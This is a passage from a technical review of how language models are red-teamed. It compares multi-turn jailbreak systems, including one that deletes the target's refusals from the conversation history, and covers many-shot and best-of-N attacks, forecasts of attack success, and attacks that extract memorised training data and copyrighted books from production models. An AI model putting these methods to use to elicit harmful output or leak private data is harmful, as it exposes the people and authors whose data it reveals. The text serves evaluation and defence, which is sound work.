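Feng and colleagues also report 61.0% on Astra with AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, but the attacker was trained on 80% of that set. The HarmBench figure is a better guide to how the attacker performs on requests outside its training data.

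### What memory of refused attempts adds

In most of these systems the attacker and the target see the same conversation. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, gave them different records. The target sees a conversation from which the failed attempts have disappeared, while the attacker keeps a short summary of what failed and why. The procedure takes a behaviour and a budget of 20 messages to the target, and works like this:

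1. The attacker model writes a message on the basis of its summary.
2. The target replies, and a judge scores the reply from 0 to 100, decides whether the behaviour occurred and gives a reason.
3. If the score beats the best so far, the exchange stays in the conversation. If not, the program deletes it, and the target never sees its own refusal.
4. In both cases another model updates the attacker's summary.
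5. The attack stops at a success or when the budget runs out. Deleted messages count towards the budget.

Novikova and colleagues tested versions with parts removed, allowing five runs per behaviour:

| Version | Behaviours broken |
|---|---|
| Full system | 51.1% |
| Deletes failed turns, and passes on the judge's reasons instead of a summary | 48.3% |
| Deletes failed turns and forgets them | 36.1% |
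| Keeps the summary but leaves failed turns in the conversation | 35.6% |

Deletion and memory each helped little alone, but together they added about 15 percentage points. A plain note of the judge's reasons did nearly as well as the summary. These figures average two tests, GPT-4o on HarmBench and Llama 3 8B on a much smaller set of tasks. Every result on the smaller set is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that it had only 15 tasks, so half the weight of each average may come from those few tasks.

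Memory also made up for a weaker attacker. On HarmBench with GPT-4o as the target, a small attacker model with the summary succeeded on 36.7% of behaviours in five runs. Crescendo, GOAT and ActorAttack reached at most 15.6% with a larger attacker model. All the targets and attackers date from 2024, and the same judge model guided the attacks and decided whether they succeeded, so the comparison between versions is more informative than the absolute rates.

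The judge's scores guided the attack less than designers of such attacks often assume. On HarmBench, later success was two to five times as likely after a reply scored above 20, but further increases added little. Conversations that reached 80 or more without succeeding later succeeded only 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those that peaked between 40 and 60. Novikova and colleagues attribute this to their rule for keeping a turn. After a near miss, hardly any reply can beat the best score, so the attacker uses the rest of its budget on messages that the program deletes. They suggest resetting the best score at that point but have not tested this.

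The method depends on the attacker controlling the conversation history. An API customer usually can, because each request contains the whole conversation and the customer's software can leave parts out. A visitor to the bookshop's website usually can't, so a tester should not give the attacker this control when the plan concerns ordinary visitors.

### What the older methods achieve on newer models

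X-Teaming's success rate of more than 96% belongs to the models of 2025. Feng and colleagues and Song and colleagues both reran the three older systems on newer targets, with 159 HarmBench behaviours each time:

| Target | Conversations per behaviour | Crescendo | GOAT | X-Teaming | Rerun by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 14.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Feng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 9.4% | 1.9% | 5.0% | Feng and colleagues |
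| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | Feng and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 10.7% | 0.6% | 3.2% | Song and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 40.9% | 3.1% | 20.1% | Song and colleagues |

Crescendo, the simplest of the three, has held up best overall. A single Crescendo conversation rarely succeeds on any of these models, but ten conversations elicited two-fifths of the behaviours from Claude Opus 4.6.

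Both teams were comparing their own systems with rivals and had little reason to tune the rivals well. But Feng's team includes Mark Russinovich, Crescendo's lead author, so it is less likely to have rerun that system carelessly. In a separate comparison, Qiao and colleagues measured 17.4% for X-Teaming on GPT-5.4, over three times the figure in the table, using a different attacker model, judge and budget.

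GOAT's scores of zero probably understate how effective it is. In the table's first three rows, an attack counts as successful only if the last reply contains the forbidden output. When Feng and colleagues counted a success at any turn, GOAT's rate on the older GPT-4o rose from 17.6% to 64.2%, while Crescendo's rose only from 43.4% to 49.1%. GOAT often obtained the forbidden output but continued the conversation until the final reply no longer contained it. A real attacker would have kept the earlier reply, so counting success at any turn measures risk better.

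The methods also differ in how much text they process. Song and colleagues counted about 84,000 tokens (pieces of text, each roughly a short word) for one GOAT attack, 27,000 for Crescendo, 12,000 for X-Teaming and 700 for CoFiBreak. Ten attacks on each of 159 behaviours would therefore take around 134 million tokens with GOAT and 42 million with Crescendo. CoFiBreak would need about one million to write its scripts, plus more computation to send them to the target and for the training beforehand.

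### Do the turns matter, or only the retries?

The early case for multi-turn testing rested on a large gap in success rates. *M2S* (2025) reports that people who attacked models through conversations succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench behaviours, while automated single-prompt attacks on strong defences succeeded on less than 10%. Skilled people ran the conversations and software ran the single-prompt attacks, so the gap may not be due to the number of turns alone.

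*Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) challenges the importance of turns by comparing conversations with repeated single-turn attempts. According to Novikova and colleagues, it argues that repeated sampling may largely explain the success of multi-turn attacks. The concern is reasonable because a ten-turn conversation gives the target ten opportunities to fail, and many systems add retries and restarts. Comparing that conversation with a single prompt would favour the conversation even if turns had no effect of their own.

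Some newer results support the challenge. Zhang and colleagues first ran each system with its published settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target, then with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. X-Teaming's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 56.6% to 31.8%. The rate for ActorBreaker, which switches to a new approach when one fails, fell from 64.8% to 30.8% on GPT-4o. Much of their success had come from additional tries. Crescendo's success rate hardly changed, but even its restricted version could retry.

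Mehrabi and colleagues ran their system, FERRET, against Llama Maverick, and its success rate was 13.7% in one-turn conversations and 21.7% in three-turn conversations. Three separate prompts, each with a 13.7% chance of success, would succeed at least once in 36% of cases if they were independent. The true figure would be lower because some requests are much harder than others, but the improvement from 13.7% to 21.7% still isn't evidence that a three-turn conversation works better than three separate prompts.

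A rough comparison at equal numbers of messages is possible with the figures from Song and colleagues. They included AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-prompt attacker that builds its prompts from a library of strategies it discovered earlier. Ten of its prompts send about as many messages to the target as one or two multi-turn conversations:

| Target | Ten AutoDAN-Turbo prompts | One Crescendo conversation | One CoFiBreak conversation |
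|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | 3.1% | 10.7% |

The separate prompts did better than both Crescendo and CoFiBreak on Claude Opus 4.6. On GPT-5-mini, they did better than Crescendo but worse than CoFiBreak. These results show no general advantage for conversations, but they can't settle whether one exists because the attackers differ in much besides the number of turns.

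Novikova and colleagues defend multi-turn attacks by citing their own experiment, in which versions with the same retry budget performed very differently depending on what the attacker remembered. This is good evidence that blind resampling doesn't fully explain the results, because what the attacker learns from a failure clearly matters. But it doesn't show that multiple turns matter, since an attacker that sends single prompts can also remember its failures, and all the rivals in their main comparison were multi-turn systems. They leave the comparison with repeated single prompts to future work.

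The evidence so far indicates that retries account for a large share of the reported success of multi-turn attacks, but the share due to the turns themselves is still unknown. Testers therefore have reason to run both multi-turn conversations and repeated attempts with separate prompts. Only conversations can expose filters that read one message at a time, while separate prompts show how much of the success would have come from retries alone.

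### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Four teams have run Crescendo against GPT-4o on HarmBench behaviours, with these results:

| Tested by | Behaviours broken | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Novikova and colleagues | 4.4% | One run of up to 20 messages, with a 2024 Mistral model as attacker |
| Feng and colleagues | 43.4% | One conversation, with only the last reply counted |
| Qiao and colleagues | 53.5% | An attacker model modified so that it would not refuse |
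| Zhang and colleagues | 79.3% | At most ten exchanges, with up to three retries per turn |

The judges also differed, and GPT-4o may have changed between the tests. Any single row could mislead a reader, since the method looks useless in the first and nearly always successful in the last.

The behaviours and the exact version of the target have to match, and so do several conditions that are easier to overlook:

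- **Messages sent to the target.** The count has to include deleted and retried messages. Chain of Attack (CoA), another multi-turn system, appears to need only 2.7 turns on AdvBench, but that figure leaves out the turns that it deletes along the way.
- **Restarts.** Three conversations that end in one success are three attempts.
- **The attacker model and its training.** A copy that has practised on the target has spent a budget that a fresh one has not.
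- **The reply that counts.** Either the last reply or any reply can decide the outcome, as long as the rule is the same for every method.
- **The judge.** Zhang and colleagues rescored one system, Foot-in-the-Door (FITD), by requiring three judges to agree, and its rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%.

The judge that steers an attack should not also decide the final result. Feng and colleagues point out that a judge model can give different verdicts on the same reply. An attack that stops at the first favourable verdict will therefore count some of the judge's errors as successes.

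The ranking of the methods changes when both the budget and the judge are controlled. In its published form, FITD scored 71.1% on GPT-5, compared with 24.1% for Crescendo. Under Zhang's common limits and with all three judges in agreement, Crescendo reached 18.3% and FITD 7.6%. X-Teaming led on GPT-5 with 25.2%, while Crescendo led on the other three targets.

The bookshop's testers could compare multi-turn attacks with single prompts on their own system by running two attackers, each with 60 messages per behaviour. One would hold twelve conversations of five turns, and the other would send 60 separate prompts. Both would use the same model and have access to the refusals they had already received, and a judge not involved in the attacks would score every reply. Conversations use more tokens per message because each turn resends the history, so the testers should report token use alongside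 the success rates.

### Faults in the attacker

An attacker that works badly makes the target look safe. The success rate doesn't reveal this, so someone has to read a sample of the transcripts, including those of failed attacks.

The most common fault is drift, where the attacker model moves away from its goal and its later messages become requests that any assistant would rightly answer. In the bookshop's test, a conversation that began with the culprit might end in a friendly discussion of how detective novels work. Feng and colleagues found that their attacker model was prone to drift before training. Memory can make drift worse. In failed attacks by Novikova's system, the summary recorded the new topic as a productive direction, and the attacker pursued it further. Testers can quickly check for drift by comparing the last message with the written behaviour. They can also try to prevent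 it by restating the original goal in the attacker's instructions at every turn.

The attacker model may also refuse to attack, as Dheekonda found with red-teaming agents. This is easy to miss in a conversation because the target agrees with the attacker's apology or safety warning, and the judge records that the target resisted. Testers can search the attacker's messages for refusals and report those conversations separately.

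An attacker that repeats one trick is hard to notice because each transcript looks fine when read alone. Reading the opening messages for many behaviours side by side will show the same persona, framing or requested format with only the subject changed. Automatic comparison can miss this repetition. Using a standard measure of textual similarity, Song and colleagues found that prompts on the same subject with different strategies scored about 0.65 on average, while prompts with the same strategy on different subjects scored about 0.35, so the measure responded mostly to the subject. They removed the subject from the comparison mathematically, and a tester can approximate this by blanking out the words that name the behaviour.

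Conversation lengths reveal faults in how the attacker model decides when to stop. If nearly every conversation has one turn, or nearly every one runs to the limit, the decision probably doesn't depend on the target's replies. Before training, Feng's attacker model tended to stop after a refusal and continue after the target had complied. Stopping after a refusal abandons attacks that might have worked. Continuing after compliance wastes messages and may push the target back into refusing, and a test that scores only the last reply will then record a success as a failure.

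## Testing with many examples and repeated attempts

An attacker can also succeed without planning a conversation, either by filling a long prompt with examples of a model complying or by sending variants of one request until one works. Both methods are easy to automate. Researchers have measured how quickly success grows with the number of examples or attempts, and testers can use those measurements to estimate how often an attack too large for them to run would succeed.

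### How examples can outweigh safety training

Language models can learn a task from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. If a prompt lists thirty book titles, each followed by a one-word genre, and ends with another title, the model will usually reply with a genre, even if the prompt contains no instructions.

A many-shot attack uses the same ability. Safety training makes refusal the most likely reply to a forbidden question asked alone. But the model predicts its reply from the whole prompt, and after hundreds of compliant answers, another compliant answer fits the pattern better than a refusal. Such prompts became possible when developers enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. During 2023, the largest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to ten million.

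### The 2024 many-shot study

The main study of the attack dates from 2024. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, attacked Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. A helpful-only model wrote the example questions and answers, and the researchers shuffled them, laid them out as a dialogue and added the test question. They used three kinds of task:

- harmful requests in four categories, tested on Claude 2.0;
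- yes-or-no questions that reveal traits such as psychopathy, tested on all five models;
- harmless questions, where the attack succeeded if Claude 2.0 replied with an insult.

The harmful requests gave these success rates:

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
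| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The longest of these prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the rates were still rising at that length. The other tasks were easier. With more than 128 examples, all five models gave the psychopathic answer almost every time. Claude 2.0 insulted the user in over half of its replies after about eight examples and in over 90% after 256. Anil and colleagues write that the attack "works consistently with 256 shots". That description fits the insults and personality questions better than the harmful requests, where the attack still failed between 27% and 61% of the time with 205 examples, depending on the category.

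A classifier built on Claude 2.0 identified which replies were refusals. Its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test cases, but it did not assess whether a compliant answer would have helped a criminal.

An attacker may not have examples on the subject they care about, so the team also tried examples on other subjects. For questions about deception, examples from only the discrimination category failed, while a mixture from all the other categories worked about as well as examples of deception. In most other categories, a mixture worked less well than matching examples but still improved as the prompt grew.

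### The power law

The team found that the attack's effect follows a power law, meaning that it depends on the number of examples raised to a fixed power:

−E[log *P*(harmful reply | *n* examples)] = *C* · *n*^(−α) + *K*

- *n* is the number of examples in the prompt.
- *P* is the probability that the model gives one particular harmful reply to the final question. Its logarithm is negative, so the minus sign makes the left side positive, and a smaller value means a likelier reply.
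- E means the average over many questions and sets of examples.
- *C* sets the starting level. With one example and *K* at zero, the left side equals *C*.
- α sets how quickly additional examples take effect.
- *K* is the level that the left side approaches as the prompt grows. If it is above zero, the attack has a limit that more examples can't overcome.

If *K* is 0 and α is 0.5, using four times as many examples halves the left side. A harmful reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 after four examples would reach 1 in 100 after 16, 1 in 10 after 64 and almost 1 in 3 after 256. A tester who counted successes in 50 replies at each length would probably see none at 4 or 16 examples and might conclude that the attack didn't work, even though the harmful reply had become 100 times as likely between those two lengths.

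Testers can see this early growth in log-probabilities, but many providers don't return them. Anil and colleagues left Google DeepMind's models out of the comparison for that reason. Without log-probabilities, a tester has to run longer prompts or collect many more replies.

The same pattern appeared on six harmless sets of questions covering logic, general knowledge and common sense. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that many-shot attacks rely on the ordinary mechanism of in-context learning. If so, it could be hard to remove the weakness without making models worse at learning from examples. Similar curves don't prove a shared mechanism, though, and the team left a direct test to later work. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the examples, so they needed fewer to reach a given chance of success.

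### Where many-shot attacks stand now

Newer models resist the standard many-shot attack much better. In the September 2026 comparison by Qiao and colleagues, a many-shot attack succeeded on 5% of HarmBench behaviours against GPT-4o and on none against Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B. However, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law as the 2024 study in a later model, Llama 3.1 8B.

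Finding no successes with one published configuration isn't enough to show that the weakness has gone. If each of the 159 behaviours were tested with one prompt, that result would still be compatible with an average success rate of almost 2%. Longer prompts might also work where shorter ones failed. When Anil and colleagues trained a model against many-shot prompts, *C* rose but α hardly changed, so the attack needed more examples and still grew stronger with each one. The choice of examples matters too, as the experiment with discrimination and deception showed.

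Many-shot prompts can also strengthen other attacks. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a prompt with 100 examples succeeded on only 6.3% of behaviours on its own. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) combined this prompt with repeated attempts and needed 274 attempts per behaviour to reach a 74% success rate, compared with 6,000 without the examples. However, if the examples were as long as those in the 2024 study, the 274 prompts would total about nine million tokens, far more than 6,000 short requests.

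A useful test therefore tries prompts of several lengths, doubling the number of examples each time up to the longest prompt the service accepts. It keeps the final questions the same at every length and draws the examples from a wide range of subjects. It also has to give the tester the same access to the conversation history that an attacker would have. At the time of the study, consumer services such as ChatGPT and claude.ai did not let users insert an invented dialogue into that history. A visitor to the bookshop's website would have to paste the whole dialogue into one message.

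### How retries add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *N* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, as given earlier. When *p* is 1%, that probability is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 87% for 200. A test with ten attempts would miss this failure about nine times out of ten, but an attacker with a simple script would probably find it within an hour.

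The formula is valid only if the attempts can turn out differently. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that either the request has to vary or the target, including its defences, has to behave partly at random. A tester who sends an identical request 100 times to a system that always gives the same reply has effectively made one attempt. This can happen by accident when a service stores and reuses its replies, or when the tester sets the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, to zero.

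An attacker usually needs only one success, so the right measure of risk is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts this with a stricter measure, the chance that all *N* attempts succeed, which is *p*^*N* if each succeeds with probability *p*. If *p* is 20%, at least one of five attempts usually succeeds, but all five succeed only 0.03% of the time. The stricter measure describes how dependable an attack is, so a low value doesn't mean the target is safe.

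### Why an average rate misleads

Behaviours differ widely in difficulty, so testers can't put an average rate into the formula. If *p* is 5% for ten of 100 behaviours and zero for the other 90, then after 100 attempts on each behaviour, each of the ten has a 99.4% chance of having been broken at least once. The attack therefore breaks about 10% of the behaviours. The average *p* is 0.5%, for which the formula gives 39%, almost four times the true figure. More attempts would widen the gap, because the true figure can never exceed 10%.

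When behaviours differ in difficulty, the formula always overestimates the success rate of repeated attempts. Additional attempts help less on a behaviour that has probably succeeded already, so a mixture of easy and hard behaviours yields fewer successes than the same number of average ones. CoFiBreak's results against Claude Opus 4.6 fit this. Its success rate was 13.2% with one script per behaviour and 52.8% with ten, while the formula would predict 76% for ten.

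Applying the formula to each behaviour separately avoids that error but introduces the opposite one. Suppose a behaviour's *p* is 0.2%. A tester who makes 100 attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no success and recording the rate as zero, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes the general problem, which is that a sample of *n* almost always gives zero if the true probability is far below 1/*n*, whether that probability is one in ten billion or far smaller.

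For budgets no larger than the test itself, there is an exact method. The tester makes *M* attempts on each behaviour without stopping at the first success, and counts the successes, *k*. The chance that a random selection of *N* of those attempts includes at least one success is

1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Averaging this over all behaviours gives the success rate for *N* attempts. With two successes in 100 attempts, the chance for a budget of ten is 19%. One set of stored results can therefore supply the figures for 1, 10 and 50 attempts, but the method can't go beyond *M*.

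### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Hughes and colleagues made repeated attempts a standard test. Their attack makes small random changes to the surface of a request while keeping it readable, sends the result, and repeats this until a judge finds a harmful reply or the attack reaches its attempt limit. It uses no attacker model and does not adapt to refusals. With up to 10,000 attempts per behaviour, it succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench behaviours against GPT-4o, 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unaltered request succeeded on 0.6% of the behaviours against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none against Gemini 1.5 Pro.

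Most successes came early. With 100 attempts, the success rate was already 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 50% on GPT-4o. The whole GPT-4o run cost $9. These models are now two years old, and these percentages don't apply to current models.

With 500 attempts, varied requests succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many behaviours as exact repeats, depending on the model. The researchers found no pattern in which changes worked. When they resent successful prompts, the prompts worked again on average 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Testers should therefore save the reply as well as the prompt, and should not treat one failed rerun as evidence that the vulnerability has been fixed.

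Behaviours that were hard to elicit from one model tended to be hard to elicit from others. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the behaviours by the number of attempts needed, the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. This is direct evidence against treating all behaviours as equally hard.

Retries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, then 1,000 attempts on a behaviour that never occurs have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged reply by hand for this reason. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed on 100% of goals when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review.

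### Forecasting a large attack from a small one

Ten thousand attempts on each of 159 behaviours come to 1.59 million requests, more than most testers can send. Hughes and colleagues looked for a way to predict the result from fewer, and found that the success rate on most models roughly followed

−log(ASR) = *a* · *N*^(−*b*)

where ASR is the share of behaviours broken after *N* attempts, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. This resembles the many-shot law, but *N* counts separate attempts here, not examples in one prompt. From the first 1,000 attempts, the formula predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. It consistently came out too low for models with high final success rates.

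Averaging over behaviours of different difficulty can produce a curve like this on its own. Attacks succeed early on the easy behaviours but take longer on the hard ones, so the total rises more slowly than the retry formula alone would suggest. Researchers disagree about how regular the curve is. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) refitted the data and found no power law for Llama 3 8B. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a theory in which a power law gives way to faster, exponential growth. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the power law is clean and attributes the apparent change to the limited size of the test sets. The dispute matters most for long extrapolations, where two curves that fit the same data can diverge.

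SABER starts from the differences between behaviours instead of from the overall curve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed it at the University of Rochester and Microsoft Research. They make *n* attempts on every behaviour and count the successes on each. They then fit a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, to describe how *p* varies across behaviours. The forecast for a larger number of attempts, *N*, is

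ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(*n*)) · (*n*/*N*)^*s*

Here *s* comes from the fitted curve and depends on how many behaviours have a *p* close to zero. Suppose 100 attempts break 60% of the behaviours. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 87% if *s* is 0.5, but 75% if *s* is 0.2, because a lower *s* means that more behaviours are nearly immune.

The team tested SABER on 12 combinations of three attacks, two targets and two judges. SABER used 100 attempts per behaviour to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Applying the retry formula to each behaviour's observed rate gave an average error of 12.04 points, mostly because it treated behaviours with no observed success as impossible to elicit. SABER's largest error was about six points, and its forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, so it is safer to treat the forecast as closer to a minimum.

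The targets were Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, and in every combination the attack succeeded on more than 70% of behaviours within 1,000 attempts. These results don't show how accurate SABER is on a well-defended target, where 100 attempts may produce almost no successes to fit.

The same data show that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's classifier as judge, random changes to the request did worse on a single attempt than ADV-LLM, a trained attacker that adds text to the end of the request. After 15 attempts the random changes did better, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of behaviours, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. A tester who chose between the two by their single-attempt success rates would have picked the one that is weaker over many attempts.

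### Forecasting the worst of many different requests

The developer of a popular service faces a different problem, because its users send enormous numbers of different requests. A small test may contain none of the requests that work. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how dangerous the worst request in a large set will be from the most dangerous ones in a small set:

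1. Measure *p*, the probability of the forbidden output, for every request in the test, including those where it is tiny.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer requests, such as one in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maximums such as record floods. To test the method, the team had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale,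 or a factor of about 50, but most of the probabilities were so small that the absolute errors averaged less than two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

Those experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute with log-probabilities. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful content. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

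A service can also be at risk when no single request is likely to succeed. If 100,000 requests each have a *p* of 0.001%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Removing only the most dangerous requests from such a set would hardly lower that chance.

Testers can use the forecasts to divide a budget between attacker models. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap attacker that could send many requests with an expensive one that could send few. Their method picked the better attacker 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking whichever was better more often. When the two differed by more than a factor of 100, the method picked correctly 79% of the time.

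*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims for precise estimates for single rare events by sampling within the model's internal activations. It proposes using the results as inputs to forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. A tester who can only send messages to a service can't use this method because it requires access to those activations.

All these forecasts assume that the larger attack resembles the smaller one. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who did not adapt to the target's replies, and SABER's fitted values apply to one attack, one target, one judge and one set of behaviours. If an attacker finds a new technique or the provider changes a filter, the tester has to collect new data before making another forecast.

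## Testing for memorised training data

To show that a model has memorised training data, a tester has to establish where its output came from, since a paragraph that reads like *The Lamp at Harrow Point* may only be a good imitation. When an attack aims at harmful output instead, a judge can usually tell from the reply alone whether it worked.

### Memorisation and extraction

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) separates memorisation, which is a fact about the model's weights, from extraction, in which the memorised text appears in the output. A model can memorise text that a given test doesn't extract, so a failed extraction doesn't show that the text is absent from the weights.

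The standard test measures discoverable extraction. The tester takes a 100-token passage *z* from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix, *z*₁…*z*₅₀) and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50, or about 37 words (the suffix, *z*₅₁…*z*₁₀₀). *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses this notation.

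This test requires a copy of the training data, which most attackers lack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, therefore studied what an outsider can extract without knowing the training set. They gave open models short random snippets of Wikipedia, collected the output and searched the training data for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose that length after comparing news articles with a training set that predated them. Apart from direct quotations, no shared passage was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

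On one model, GPT-Neo 6B, they could compare the two approaches on the same 16,647 passages:

| | Standard test succeeded | Standard test failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's attack succeeded | 1,799 | 618 |
| Outsider's attack failed | 3,211 | 11,019 |

After the model had generated several hundred billion tokens, the outsider's attack had recovered just over a third of the passages that the standard test found, plus 618 that the test missed. The standard test is therefore a useful estimate of what attackers might obtain, but not a strict upper limit. The passages tested came from an earlier study of memorisation and were unusually rich in memorised text. In the standard test, many models reproduce roughly 1% of their whole training sets.

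### Why the standard test fails on chat models

A model trained only to predict text continues any passage it receives. A chat model receives the passage inside a user's message and starts its reply after a marker that opens its turn, so it tends to answer the passage instead of continuing it. Its developer may also have trained it to refuse requests for training data.

Nasr and colleagues measured the effect on the ChatGPT of 2023. They took 1,000 long passages they had already extracted from the model by other means, so they knew it had memorised them. When they gave the model each passage without its last 50 tokens, it completed only 3.5% of them exactly. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a closely related model without the conversational training, completed 75%. A developer who ran the standard test only on the chat version would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

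### The 2023 attack on ChatGPT

Prompting ChatGPT with random snippets didn't work well either. Only 0.02% of its 50 million tokens of output belonged to a 50-token run that the researchers could find in public web text, compared with 0.85% for the Instruct model. They then found an unusual kind of request that made ChatGPT produce text resembling raw web pages instead of conversation. Much of this text was nonsense, but it contained word-for-word training data at 150 times the usual rate. With $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, including paragraphs from novels, whole poems, computer code and people's contact details. The longest was over 4,000 characters.

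Because OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, the researchers combined four public training sets into nine terabytes of text to search instead. They built a sorted index to find exact matches quickly. A long match doesn't prove that OpenAI used that particular copy, but it makes coincidence very unlikely. The search also missed many matches. When the researchers checked 494 outputs by hand with Google, they found 150 on the web, while the nine terabytes contained only 70. A tester who searched only 200 gigabytes would have found slightly under 20% of the matches in the full set.

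The Instruct model's 75% is the best evidence of what chat training did. Both models had memorised the same passages, so chat training evidently left the text in the weights but made the chat model less likely to produce it. Nasr and colleagues conclude that outsiders will struggle to check such a model's privacy unless they can also test the model it was built from.

They discovered the flaw on July 11, told OpenAI on August 30 and waited 90 days before publishing. They credit OpenAI with helping to mitigate the flaw but don't describe what it changed. Blocking one kind of request would leave the memorised text in the model, where another attack could reach it. A later version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), used two attacks to recover thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial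 models. Cooper, a co-author, explains that one experiment used OpenAI's public API to fine-tune ChatGPT, or train it further on examples supplied by the customer. The fine-tuned model then reproduced parts of *New York Times* articles from its original training data. A provider that sells fine-tuning therefore has to test fine-tuned versions as well as the ordinary service.

### Extracting books from production models

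Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract particular books, whereas the ChatGPT attack did not target specific text. In August and September 2025, they attacked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 through the ordinary APIs. They tested thirteen books, eleven of them under copyright in the United States, and mostly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised heavily. They also tested a novel published on July 31, 2025, too late for any of the four models to have trained on it.

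The procedure had two phases:

1. **A feasibility probe.** The researchers gave the model the beginning of the book's opening sentence or two and asked it to continue. The probe succeeded if the reply contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the part they had withheld. If a model refused, they used best-of-N, with up to 10,000 attempts.
2. **Repeated continuation.** If the probe succeeded, they kept asking the model to go on. They stopped when it refused, wrote a closing phrase such as "The End" or reached the limit on requests.

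The model received none of the book's text beyond the opening, so any long match with later passages had to come from the model. The probe avoids sending hundreds of requests that are unlikely to succeed, but a match in the probe doesn't count as extraction because the withheld text is too short.

### Near-verbatim recall

A model that reproduces 70,000 words will change some of them, so a test that demands an exact copy would record a failure. Ahmed and colleagues instead calculate near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that appear in the output in long, almost exact passages and in the right order:

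1. Find the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then repeat the search in the text before and after it. This gives an ordered list of matching blocks.
2. Merge neighbouring blocks if no more than two unmatched words separate them in either text and the two gaps differ by at most one word.
3. Drop every block with fewer than 20 matched words.
4. Merge again, now allowing gaps of up to ten words that differ by at most three.
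5. Drop every block with fewer than 100 matched words.
6. Add up the matched words in the remaining blocks and divide by the number of words in the book.

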